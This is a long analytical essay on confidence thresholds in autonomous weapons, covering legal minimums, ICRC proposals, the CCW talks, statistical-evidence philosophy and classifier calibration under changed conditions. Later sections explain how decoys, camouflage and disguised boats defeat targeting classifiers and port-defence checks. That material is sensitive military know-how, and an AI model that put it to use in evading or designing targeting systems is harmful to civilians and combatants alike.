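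Existing law partly guards against commanders treating a legal minimum as sufficient. Article 57 would still apply above the minimum, so a commander who could easily get a second look at a lorry would have to do so even if the first look had met it. The ICRC adds that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse a commander from taking feasible precautions, including those possible only with a different weapon. But a number is easier to enforce than a duty to do better where feasible, and a busy staff will tend to focus on the requirement that gets checked.

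### What a legal minimum would do to the threshold

Much of the objection that one figure can't suit every place disappears if the law sets a minimum for the probability that an object is a target, rather than for the raw score. The table illustrates this with the invented classifier, assuming a desert road with 50 civilian and 50 military vehicles a day, and the city from the earlier example, with 20,000 civilian and 40 military ones.

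| Minimum probability | Military vehicles found on the desert road (of 50) | Military vehicles found in the city (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 43 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 33 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 22 | Fewer than 1 |

Under the same legal rule, the weapon would be useful on the road and nearly useless in the city, where civilian vehicles are much more common. Supporters of a floor would consider this the right result. Armies could still use the classifier in the city to suggest vehicles for people to examine, and the floor would give them a reason to build a better one.

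The rule's weak point is the estimate of how many civilians are around. If the commander's staff expect the sensors to see 2,000 civilian vehicles a day when the true figure is 20,000, they will set the threshold too low. A vehicle that just meets the supposed 95 percent minimum will then have only a 66 percent chance of being military, even though nobody has formally broken the rule. A law of this kind would therefore need a second rule about who estimates the traffic, from what data and how recently, and it would have to require caution when the data are poor.

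States have agreed on numerical limits in weapons treaties before, including limits on failure rates. In 1996 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed that no more than 10 percent of the anti-personnel mines that forces scatter from aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and that no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some weapons from its ban if, among other conditions, they contain fewer than ten submunitions.

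The precedent has limits because a misidentification rate changes with the traffic, the weather and the enemy's camouflage, while the failure rate of mines is roughly the same from place to place. Engineers can measure it by laying a thousand mines, waiting 120 days and counting the live ones. The mine rules also suggest that a minimum standard may not be enough. The ICRC recounts that most countries soon decided that restrictions did not protect civilians well enough, and in 1997 they agreed to ban anti-personnel mines entirely.

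A law could also require a threshold without setting its value. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires makers of high-risk civilian systems to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The maker chooses the figures, but must do so before testing and be able to justify them. The act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. A similar rule for weapons would require a written false positive rate, which would help investigators and parliaments, but a government could still choose a high one.

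### The ICRC's alternative

The ICRC would rather restrict where autonomous weapons may operate and what they may attack, so that the threshold matters less. It wants a treaty that allows them to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, location or purpose, which can change within hours. In its example, a weapon set to attack utility trucks used by the enemy is likely to be triggered by similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. A tank's military status doesn't change in this way, and fewer civilian objects resemble one. The ICRC also wants to limit duration, area and the number of strikes, and to keep these weapons out of places where civilians are present. It would ban those that target people, and not only because of error rates.

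The case for a legal minimum rests partly on a strict reading of existing law. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if the user activates a weapon against enemy troop carriers when they could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. In effect, this reading caps expected mistakes close to zero, although the ICRC does not give a figure. In the invented city, even setting C would be expected to flag ten civilian vehicles a day, so all three settings would be unlawful on this reading. Reducing the expected number to one vehicle in a hundred days would take a threshold of about 4.9, at which the weapon would find about one of the 40 military vehicles each day.

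The organisation is also wary of relying on probabilities at all. It finds it "difficult to accept" that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of a swarm whose behaviour can be forecast only as a probability distribution. Armed forces would reply that gunners have always relied on such distributions, because shells scatter around the point at which they aim. The comparison is partly fair, but a shell that misses usually lands near a place that a person chose, whereas a classifier can mistake something for a target anywhere in the area it searches.

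Restrictions on place and type of target are easier for outsiders to check than error rates, because an observer can often tell whether a weapon operated in a town or struck a bus without access to its software. But they rule out uses in which a very good classifier might spare civilians whom less precise weapons would kill. They also don't remove the need for a threshold, since a weapon limited to tanks still has to classify objects as tanks. A treaty could combine restrictions with a minimum probability, relying mainly on the restrictions in populated areas and applying the minimum to whatever they permit.

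The ICRC concedes that countries disagree about which limits follow from existing law, and gives this as a reason to negotiate new rules. Its paper doesn't cover decision aids, so the treaty it proposes wouldn't apply to the nomination threshold.

### Error rates at the UN talks

Negotiations on autonomous weapons have taken place mainly in Geneva, under the same convention that produced the mine rules. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked for years on what it called "elements of an instrument". The 18 December 2025 version of its draft, the *Rolling text*, contains no error rate, confidence score or threshold.

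Several of the draft's provisions would still affect people who set thresholds. Under one, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. If a threshold counts as a mission parameter, this would rule out the weapons that Schmitt and Thurnher imagined, which would raise or lower their own thresholds as conditions changed. It would not prevent a commander from changing the threshold by radio. The draft also recommends a review of any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies targets. As with the American directive, it is unclear whether lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 would qualify.

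Other passages call for realistic testing and for measures against biased data and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Most of these are things states "should" do. The firm prohibitions largely restate existing law, including a ban on using such weapons if their effects cannot be "anticipated and limited" as that law requires. A government could comply with the whole draft without telling anyone, even its own commanders, how many civilian vehicles its weapon misidentifies.

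The draft even lacked language on predictability, traceability and reliability, the nearest verbal equivalent of an error rate. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, some participants complained in early 2026 that this previously agreed language was missing and asked for it back. Some governments also resisted any suggestion that the text created new duties. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that references to control and human judgment set no legal standards beyond existing law, and that the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty.

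The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Sari, points out that this wording may cover sensors and analytical software merely because they can feed data to a weapon. That broad reading could bring some targeting software, and its nomination threshold, under rules written for weapons. Sari thinks it unclear whether the experts intended this.

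Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report didn't reflect all the progress the experts had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The ICRC's working paper for the session (2026) proposed adding to the report the ban on weapons that target people and the restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature. It did not propose a maximum error rate, which is consistent with the ICRC's view that legal judgments about targets can't be reduced to numbers.

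The convention's 128 parties then had to decide at a review conference in November whether to start negotiations. The plan before them provided for fifteen days of talks in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Support seemed broad, since 163 countries had voted on 29 October for a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject.

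But decisions under the convention require consensus. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), at around two in the morning on the last night of the conference, the proposal was still to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both were gone. The parties agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its content and legal status open. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) likewise reports that they could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules.

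The published accounts of the conference mention no discussion of error rates or adjustable thresholds. Delegates spent the week debating whether to negotiate at all, so a treaty that sets a minimum probability is at best years away, and Russia or the United States could veto it. Countries that want such a treaty could agree on one among themselves, as they did when they banned anti-personnel mines outside the convention, though the largest military powers might again stay out. A government can also write a minimum into its own rules of engagement without other countries' consent, as Obama did.

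## The case that no score can justify attacking a person

Some critics of autonomous weapons argue that no confidence score can justify attacking a person, whereas engineers, commanders and lawmakers who disagree about the threshold still assume that some score is high enough. The critics say a score gives, at best, the share of people resembling the target who are combatants. A higher threshold raises that share but gives no information about what that person has done, so they see the same defect in a threshold of 0.99 as in one of 0.7. Legal scholars and philosophers have debated a courtroom puzzle with the same difficulty since the 1970s.

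### Ninety-nine prisoners out of a hundred

Suppose that 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard join a riot and kill a guard. A video shows one man standing apart, but nobody can identify him. Prosecutors pick a prisoner at random and charge him, with no other evidence. He is 99 percent likely to be guilty, yet most people would refuse to convict him. The philosopher Ross notes that psychologists have confirmed this reluctance.

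Courts are often reluctant to rely on statistics alone. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two lawsuits over harm caused by a bus. In one, a witness who is right about 70 percent of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70 percent of the buses in the area. A court will typically accept the witness's testimony and reject the market share as proof, though the chance of a mistake is the same.

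In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a taxi that forces a Mrs Smith into a parked car at night, in a town where six in ten taxis belong to Red Cab. If a witness says that the taxi looked red, its being red would explain why it looked red to him. Thomson thought that Red Cab's market share has no such causal connection with the accident. She calls evidence with that connection individualised, and accepts that it can be less reliable than a good statistic. But she argues that a jury relying on it is not merely lucky when its verdict is right.

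She compares a jury without such evidence to a man who believes that his friend will lose a lottery because the friend holds only five of the hundred tickets. He is probably right, but he doesn't know it, and he wouldn't know it even if there were a million tickets. Critics of thresholds can likewise argue that a higher score makes an identification more likely to be right without turning it into knowledge.

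Thomson thinks people must be surer that they have the causal link the more the harm of wrongly relying on a claim exceeds the harm of wrongly ignoring it. In targeting, the balance of these harms would determine how sure a commander must be that the evidence depends on facts about this person. A high probability that the person is a combatant would not be enough.

Enoch and colleagues offer a simpler test, which they call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. The case against the prisoner fails this test because the prosecutors would have had the same video and the same 99 percent if he had been the one who stood apart. A DNA match also comes with a probability, but it passes because investigators would most likely not have found the suspect's DNA at the scene if he had not committed the crime.

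### A rifle in the hand and a place on a list

A classifier's output can therefore be statistical without being the kind of evidence that troubles courts. Error rates help show the difference. Suppose a commander knows that 950 of the 1,000 people in a camp are fighters, and treats everyone there as a target. Precision is 95 percent, but the false positive rate is 100 percent, because every civilian in the camp is targeted too. Now suppose a detector examines a town of 1,000 fighters and 5,000 civilians, and flags 950 of the fighters and 50 of the civilians. Precision is again 95 percent, but the false positive rate is 1 percent. If a flagged man had been a civilian, the detector would most probably not have flagged him.

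A law that required only a 95 percent probability that a target is real would allow both attacks. Anyone who takes the prisoner puzzle seriously has a reason to demand a low false positive rate as well, which would rule out the attack on the camp. Even then, a detector that flags only 1 percent of all civilians may flag nearly every hunter.

The strength of the evidence also depends on what the software detects. When it finds a rifle in a man's hands, the rifle caused the pixels that produced the score, so the detection is individualised evidence that he is holding a rifle, but not that he is a fighter. Thomson makes the same distinction about Mrs Smith, whose sight of the vehicle was evidence that it was a taxi but not that it was a red one. In many places, shepherds and policemen carry rifles. Someone who attacks every man with a rifle is relying on the share of armed men in the district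 who are fighters, which is as much a bare statistic as the share of taxis that are red. A uniform is better evidence that someone is a fighter, since people usually wear one because they belong to an army, and firing at troops is better evidence still.

Other systems, such as Israel's Lavender, reportedly score people by their resemblance to known members of an armed group. Whether such a score is a bare statistic depends on its inputs. Regular calls to a field commander may be an effect of membership, while age, sex and home district are not. Thomson accepts that numbers can be individualised evidence. For example, if an employer's workforce differs sharply in race from the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both that gap and the employer's refusal to hire a particular applicant. Records of calls and movements could be individualised evidence in a similar way.

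The harder question is whether the man would have had a low score if he weren't a member. A field commander's brother, or the doctor who treats his men, may call many of the same people and visit many of the same houses as a member does. Developers could test for this by comparing the scores of members and non-members from the same families and streets. If the scores are about the same, they mostly reflect family and neighborhood ties rather than membership. Raising the threshold would then select the people who most resemble members, and the brother might be among the last to be excluded.

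### Surrender, wounds and the ICRC's ban

The ICRC argues for its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people on the basis of the law of armed conflict, setting ethical objections aside. Under that law, an enemy soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds. A sensor may not distinguish a soldier laying down his weapon and raising his hands from one about to shoulder a weapon and fire. Wounded soldiers may lie still, or crawl towards the enemy line for help. Even a white flag has no settled meaning, since France and Belgium regard it as a sign of surrender while Canada and the United States regard it as an offer to talk.

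Raising the threshold does not protect a soldier who is surrendering. He is still an enemy soldier, so a score of 0.99 for "enemy soldier" would be correct and the attack would still be unlawful. A test that counted only whether the software had recognised soldiers would miss this error, though it would catch an ordinary false positive. The ICRC adds that deploying large numbers of weapons that cannot recognise when a person is surrendering or wounded could violate the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors.

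This part of the case depends on what software can recognise, and developers could train a weapon to hold fire when it detects raised hands. The ICRC doubts that any general description of a target could cover all the signs that a person is protected. It also points out that countries regulated anti-personnel mines more strictly than anti-vehicle mines, and it wants the same distinction for autonomous weapons before they are widely deployed against people.

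### Killing by category

In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) object more to the process of killing with autonomous weapons than to its errors. They argue that these weapons continue a history of systematic killing, in which people sort others into a category and then kill its members. Sorting people this way hides the differences that would show whether a particular person may be attacked, and that person has no way to dispute the classification. Renic and Schwarz write that the target of such a weapon becomes known "through statistical probability", perhaps with little regard for how he behaves or what he intends.

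Their examples include colonial wars, the Nazi camps and the American war in Vietnam, although they stress that they are not equating autonomous weapons with genocide. In Vietnam, commanders measured success by the number of enemy dead, and soldiers came to see anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes as a potential enemy. In the later American drone campaigns, an intelligence source said, analysts stopped using a target's name and called him a "selector". Barack Obama recalled having to remind those involved that the killing wasn't "target practice".

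In all these cases people did the sorting and the killing. The history is good evidence against broad categories and quotas, whoever applies them, but weaker evidence that a machine makes matters worse. Renic and Schwarz accept that the problem is older than the technology but argue that software intensifies it. They say their objection is strongest in cities and counterterrorism, where a weapon would have to do much more than recognise a uniform.

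Their claim about dignity doesn't depend on error rates. The same missile does the same damage when a pilot guides it, so they argue that the wrong lies in letting a system that cannot weigh a person's moral worth select that person for death. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins write in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics of autonomous weapons have struggled to explain why it matters morally whether a machine or a human kills a soldier.

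In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept for the sake of argument that machines may follow the law better than soldiers do. The law permits attacks on enemy soldiers but doesn't require them, and a human can choose to hold fire. A weapon attacks whatever meets its criteria. Raising the threshold would spare people whose identity is uncertain, but a soldier who lets a frightened boy run away may have no doubt that the boy is an enemy soldier. Commanders could program some restraint in advance, for example by forbidding attacks on anyone who is retreating. But that would be a general rule, and Shany and Shereshevsky value the freedom to spare someone whom the rules allow one to kill.

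### What the replies leave standing

Every identification is uncertain, including a soldier's. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that supposedly direct evidence also rests on generalisations, such as how often witnesses like this one are right. Thomson's answer is that people can be more or less sure that they have found a causal link, and that statistics may be what makes them sure. She can therefore grant that all evidence is ultimately statistical and still distinguish a witness's testimony from evidence about market share.

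Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, compares these weapons with soldiers and points out that frightened and tired people misperceive and stereotype. He adds that a weapon doesn't decide anything, because it follows targeting rules that humans gave it. This reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that a human who pulls the trigger always judges the target as an individual. A soldier who shoots a young man because most young men in that village are fighters is using the reasoning in the prisoner puzzle, while a detector that responds to muzzle flashes is not. The objection based on the puzzle therefore applies to some human decisions and doesn't apply to some machine ones.

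A second reply is that an attacker, unlike a criminal court, needs to establish a person's status and not his guilt. An enemy soldier is a lawful target even while asleep in barracks, whatever he has personally done. This weakens the analogy with a trial for regular armies. The reply is less convincing for civilians who take up arms, because they lose protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, so the attacker has to judge their conduct. It also doesn't address the risk of mistaking a civilian for a soldier, which is the reason for the doubt rule.

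Enoch and colleagues make an argument about incentives that also applies outside courtrooms. Suppose 990 of 1,000 spectators at a stadium got in without paying. If a court would convict any of them on that figure alone, buying a ticket would not protect a spectator from conviction. Likewise, if a system flags young men in a district whatever they do, staying out of the fighting doesn't make them any safer, and an armed group's recruiters can tell them so. This would affect residents only if they worked out what triggers the attacks, but repeated strikes would give them some idea.

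The most serious reply is Heller's objection that an argument from duty or dignity would prohibit autonomous weapons even if they killed fewer civilians. Enoch and colleagues, whose test strongly supports the case against scores, agree that accuracy comes first. They ask whether a parent would want a child tried in criminal courts that convict only on the better kind of evidence or in courts that convict fewer innocent people. Choosing the first kind of court, they say, would be "epistemological fetishism". They repeat in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* that the theory of knowledge does not by itself settle what courts should do.

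The parent's choice is less obvious when the errors fall on one group. A hypothetical town has 20,000 civilians, 2,000 of them young men from one district. Soldiers would wrongly kill 10 people, spread evenly, so everybody would face a risk of 1 in 2,000. A system that ranks people by resemblance would wrongly kill 5, all of them among those young men. Total deaths would halve, but the young men's risk would rise to 1 in 400. A parent who didn't know where the child would live should choose the system, but a parent whose son will live in that district should not. Counting deaths is a reasonable way to compare the two, but it ignores who bears the risk, and relying on a bare statistic tends to concentrate that risk.

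Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, examine the figures Heller cites for machine recognition. The 94.78 percent figure for object recognition comes from a company's own material, and the figure of nearly 95 percent for spotting weapons comes from a promotional video for a product that scans people in shopping malls and hotels. They object that Heller compares flawed soldiers with an ideal machine, and call the belief that machines will outperform humans in battle "an article of faith". Software has improved much since those figures appeared, but a higher score in a shopping mall would still be little evidence that it can tell fighters from farmers. Testing whether software does this better than soldiers would take a trial in which both judged the same scenes.

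### People and tanks

The objection has little force against a weapon that attacks only tanks, radars or warships. Such a weapon detects a tank by its shape and heat, with no need for evidence of past conduct, and a tank's military status rarely depends on anyone's intentions. The people inside may die, but their presence in a fighting vehicle is evidence about them that no list could supply. The ICRC's proposal also distinguishes between targeting objects and targeting people. The problem of surrender remains in part, because a weapon that recognised only the vehicle would still endanger a crew climbing out with raised hands.

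At the other extreme, a weapon attacks people because data about their contacts and movements make them look like members of an armed group. This evidence may be no better than the case against the prisoner, and a high threshold can make it look stronger than it is. A weapon that fires at people who are shooting falls in between, because its evidence concerns what they are doing, though it still has to detect when they stop.

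Using a score to nominate a person for review is easier to defend than using it to justify an attack, just as police may follow up a statistical lead that no court would accept as proof. The reviewer then has to find evidence specific to that person beyond the score itself, such as a weapon in use or a uniform.

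## Whether a threshold set in one place holds in another

Most objections to killing people based on a score don't apply to an unmistakable tank, but a threshold that works well against tanks on one front may work badly in a city fifty kilometres away, even with the same software and camera. People who would fix the threshold during testing assume that the error rates they measure will hold elsewhere, while people who would leave it to commanders assume that they won't. Experiments under changed conditions mostly support the second assumption, but they also suggest that a commander without local data could not choose a much better threshold.

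### The same flag in a city and at the front

Suppose sensors examine 1,000 vehicles in a city, 10 of them military, and 1,000 on a stretch of front, 500 of them military. At any given threshold, the hypothetical classifier finds the same share of the military vehicles in both places and flags the same share of the civilian ones.

| Setting | Military vehicles flagged, city | Civilian vehicles flagged, city | Precision, city | Precision, front |
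|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 50 | 15% | 95% |
| B | 6 | 5 | 56% | 99% |
| C | 3.5 | 0.5 | 88% | 99.9% |

At setting A, a flag is nearly always right at the front and wrong about six times out of seven in the city. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, explains the difference:

odds that a flagged vehicle is military = odds before the flag × (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate)

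The ratio in brackets depends on the classifier and its threshold setting, and at A it is 90 ÷ 5, or 18. The odds before the flag depend on the place. They are 1 to 1 at the front and 10 to 990, or 1 to 99, in the city. Multiplying by 18 gives odds of 18 to 1 at the front, or 95 percent, and 18 to 99 in the city, or 15 percent. The flag is equally strong evidence in both places, but a vehicle in the city is much more likely to be civilian to begin with.

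If a vehicle barely passes A, the chance that it is military is 63 percent at the front and less than 2 percent in the city.

Real detectors show the same effect. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime driving scenes and tested them, without adjustment, in fog, rain, snow and darkness. For the detector YOLO11m, precision on trucks fell from 67 percent in clear weather to 13 percent at night. Darkness probably contributed, since the detector found only 23 percent of the trucks at night, compared with 59 percent by day. But trucks were also much rarer in the night images, with 22 in 487 images compared with 2,205 in 3,563.

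The published rates imply about 0.18 false truck alarms per image by day and 0.07 at night, so false alarms became rarer even as precision fell sharply. If the night images had contained as many trucks per image as the daytime ones, with recall and false alarms unchanged from the night test, precision would have been about 66 percent. This estimate is rough, because the detector found only five trucks at night and the threshold may have differed between the tests, but most of the fall in precision seems to have come from the shortage of trucks.

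### Measuring and correcting calibration

Thresholds would be easier to carry from place to place if a score of 0.9 always meant a 90 percent chance of being right. Engineers test for this by sorting detections into bins by score and comparing the average score in each bin with the share of its detections that are correct. A reliability diagram plots one against the other, and the points for a perfectly calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to a single number:

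ECE = Σ (n_m ÷ n) × |accuracy_m − average score_m|

Here n_m is the number of detections in bin m and n is the total. An ECE of 0.05 means the scores are off by five percentage points on average.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, showed that networks had become more accurate but less well calibrated. On a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a five-layer network of an older design had an ECE of 4.9 percent, while a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5 percent because its scores were much too high. They suggest one reason is that a large network can keep reducing its training loss by becoming more confident, even after it classifies almost all of its training examples correctly, and this extra confidence isn't justified on new images.

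The simplest remedy, temperature scaling, worked best on image tasks. It divides the network's raw outputs by a single number T before converting them to scores. Engineers choose T to make the scores fit labelled examples the network hasn't trained on. With two classes and T = 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75. Temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 percent.

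With two classes, temperature scaling doesn't change the order of detections, so it doesn't move the ROC curve or make any error less common. It only gives people a more accurate idea of what each threshold means. In this example, a commander who wants a 90 percent probability would have to set the threshold on the unscaled scores at about 0.99, but might have set it at 0.90 without temperature scaling.

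Temperature scaling also can't correct for a change in the base rate. Suppose the scores are perfectly calibrated at the front, so that a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. In the city, each vehicle's starting odds of being a target are 99 times lower, so a score of 0.99 means a 50 percent chance and a score of 0.5 means a 1 percent chance. Correcting for this requires multiplying the odds by a constant, but temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 at 0.5 whatever the value of T. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) uses a method that can both shift and stretch the scores, so it could handle either problem if someone supplies correct answers from the new place.

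### Weather, camouflage and unfamiliar images

Guo and colleagues assumed that new images would come from the same source as those used for the correction. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) dropped that assumption and distorted test photographs in 16 ways, including blur, at five strengths each. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the median ECE across the distortions was 0.102 for an uncorrected network and 0.072 after temperature scaling on clean images. Averaging the outputs of ten separately trained networks gave a median of 0.032.

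The benefit of temperature scaling shrank as the distortion grew, and on a set of advertising data it did more harm than good. Most of the networks also gave high scores to kinds of images they had never trained on. A targeting system could similarly label an unfamiliar piece of farm machinery a tank with high confidence. Using ten networks helps, but it takes ten times the computing, which may be too much for a small munition.

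Calibration varied widely among the detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested in 2026. Three YOLO detectors kept an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.03 in every kind of weather, while the ECE of a detector built on a different design, DETR, rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night. The YOLO models missed objects despite their good calibration. YOLO11m's mean average precision across cars, buses, trucks and people fell by 54 percent at night, though it hardly changed in fog. Bloomberg has reported that Project Maven's software has a similar weakness in snow.

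A low ECE can be misleading because it averages over all detections, most of which may be irrelevant. Suppose a detector produces 9,800 boxes with scores of 0.01, of which 1 percent are correct, and 200 boxes with scores of 0.9, of which half are correct. Its ECE is only 0.008, but half of the boxes above any sensible engagement threshold are wrong. Errors on rare classes also have little effect on the average, and trucks made up only 22 of the 2,908 labelled objects in the night images.

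Changed conditions can make a classifier miss more military vehicles or flag more civilian ones. If darkness or camouflage makes military vehicles look less military, their bell curve shifts down. In the invented classifier, a shift of one standard deviation would cut the share of military vehicles that setting B finds from 63 to 25 percent and leave the false positive rate unchanged. If civilian vehicles start to look more military, perhaps because families cover their cars with branches to hide from drones, their curve shifts up. A shift of one standard deviation would raise B's false positive rate from 0.5 to 5.7 percent. The operator would see more targets and might take them for an enemy build-up.

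Lowering the threshold can make up for the first kind of change, but it also produces more false alarms. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) allowed a detector to miss at most 20 percent of the objects in an image on average. With a threshold that met this limit on clear days, the detector missed 28 to 36 percent at night. Separate thresholds for night conditions met the limit again, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. In a second dataset, a detector with a single threshold for all weather missed 25 percent of objects in fog, while separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept misses just under 20 percent with only 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. Local thresholds therefore worked well in the second dataset, but at night in the first, the detector had become so much worse that no threshold would have worked well.

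Camouflage does similar damage. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on ordinary photographs of 15 kinds of military vehicle. On a test with seven of them, its mean average precision fell from 86.6 for uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 for vehicles under foliage, netting or special paint. Most of the pictures were close-ups in which a person could easily see that there was a vehicle, and the difficulty was in telling one type from another. That matters when the enemy and an ally use similar types of tank. Adding artificially camouflaged pictures to the training data raised the score to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the loss.

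None of these three experiments measured how often civilian vehicles were mistaken for military ones in the new conditions, which is the figure civilians would care about most.

Changes in apparent size can also upset calibration. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) tested how well two detectors' scores indicate that a patch of an image is empty. Correcting the scores on patches of one size reduced the expected calibration error from 0.99 to 0.002, but on patches of other sizes the error returned to roughly its uncorrected level. A correction made at one flying height may therefore not hold at another.

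Vision-language models, which take both images and text, show mixed results. *RoboJev* (2026) describes one that judges whether a robot has completed a task. Its ECE rose from 3.2 percent on a familiar robot arm to 14.8 percent in unfamiliar settings. Its scores in those settings were often too low, so a threshold of 0.9 would be stricter than intended. By contrast, *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average ECE of 2.8 percent with a new training method and 3.2 percent without it, in tests that included sketches and artistic renditions.

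The survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that calibration errors within one detector can differ by class, size and region. A commander who found the software too cautious about tanks therefore could not assume it was too cautious about lorries.

When an operator questions a vision-language model in words, the confidence stated in its answer can differ from its internal probabilities. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports this gap in two models tested on degraded images. Temperature scaling didn't help, because rescaling a number can't add information it lacks. If a targeting aid's answer includes the phrase "90 percent sure," that figure may need testing separately from the underlying score.

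### Decoys and disguises

An enemy, unlike the weather, can learn what raises or lowers the score and act on it. *The Washington Post* reported in August 2022 that wooden Ukrainian replicas of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. A replica that scores high is a false positive, and raising the threshold does little to exclude it because its makers built it to look real.

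Suppose the enemy adds 200 dummy vehicles to the 1,000 vehicles at the front, and the classifier can't tell the dummies from real vehicles. In a second case, the enemy also camouflages the real vehicles, which lowers their scores by one standard deviation.

| Situation at the front | Precision at A | Precision at B | Precision at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 200 decoys | 69% | 71% | 71% |
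| 200 decoys, real vehicles camouflaged | 60% | 49% | 37% |

In the last row, a stricter threshold increases the share of missiles wasted, because the vehicles that look most like launchers are now mostly decoys. No test on data without decoys would have revealed this, and a commander who responded to wasted missiles by raising the threshold would make the problem worse.

Decoys mainly make the attacker waste ammunition, though they can endanger anyone living nearby. Disguising weapons as civilian objects puts civilians at more direct risk. The law of armed conflict allows camouflage and decoys but forbids fighters to pose as civilians in order to kill, and some do it anyway. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026), a study of how to protect a port from uncrewed attack boats, cites Houthi attacks in the Red Sea that used fishing boats loaded with explosives, some carrying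 dummies in place of a crew.

He first tried printed patches designed to confuse the camera's software. In computer tests of 420 configurations, patches hid a boat in up to 29 percent of attempts but never made the software label a hostile boat as harmless. A simple way to counter hiding is to raise an alarm whenever the radar detects a boat that the camera doesn't. A disguised boat defeats this check, because both sensors detect it and the camera labels it a fishing boat. Its low threat score is reasonable, since real fishing boats look the same.

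Reifschneider addresses this by adding evidence that is harder to fake. His software compares a boat's speed, and how fast it closes on the port, with the recorded behaviour of ordinary boats of its apparent type. In simulated direct attacks at 15 to 20 knots, starting within four nautical miles, the closing-speed check caught 94 to 95 percent of boats that the camera had labelled recreational, while a check on speed alone caught 12 percent. The two checks together also flagged 4.9 percent of all innocent traffic and 12.3 percent of recreational boats.

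Those percentages look worse given how rare attacks are. In a port that 200 recreational boats approach each day, the checks would flag about 25 of them daily, or some 9,000 a year, and perhaps none would be an attacker. That may be tolerable for sending a patrol boat to look, but opening fire on that basis would be indefensible. An attacker could also stay slow enough to pass both checks, though it would then need at least 31 minutes to cover six miles, or turn towards the port late and cut the warning to about a minute.

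### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses labelled examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. It assumes nothing about how the network works or whether its scores are calibrated. It usually produces a set of possible labels, such as "tank or tractor", that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Aaron Roth, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, explained the steps to a US Army workshop in 2022, according to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023).

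Engineers start with n labelled examples that the model hasn't trained on and score how badly each true label fits the model's prediction. They choose a tolerable error rate, α, and list the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number. For a new example, the prediction set includes every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) guarantees that the set contains the true label with a probability of at least 1 − α and, if no two scores tie, at most 1 − α + 1 ÷ (n + 1).

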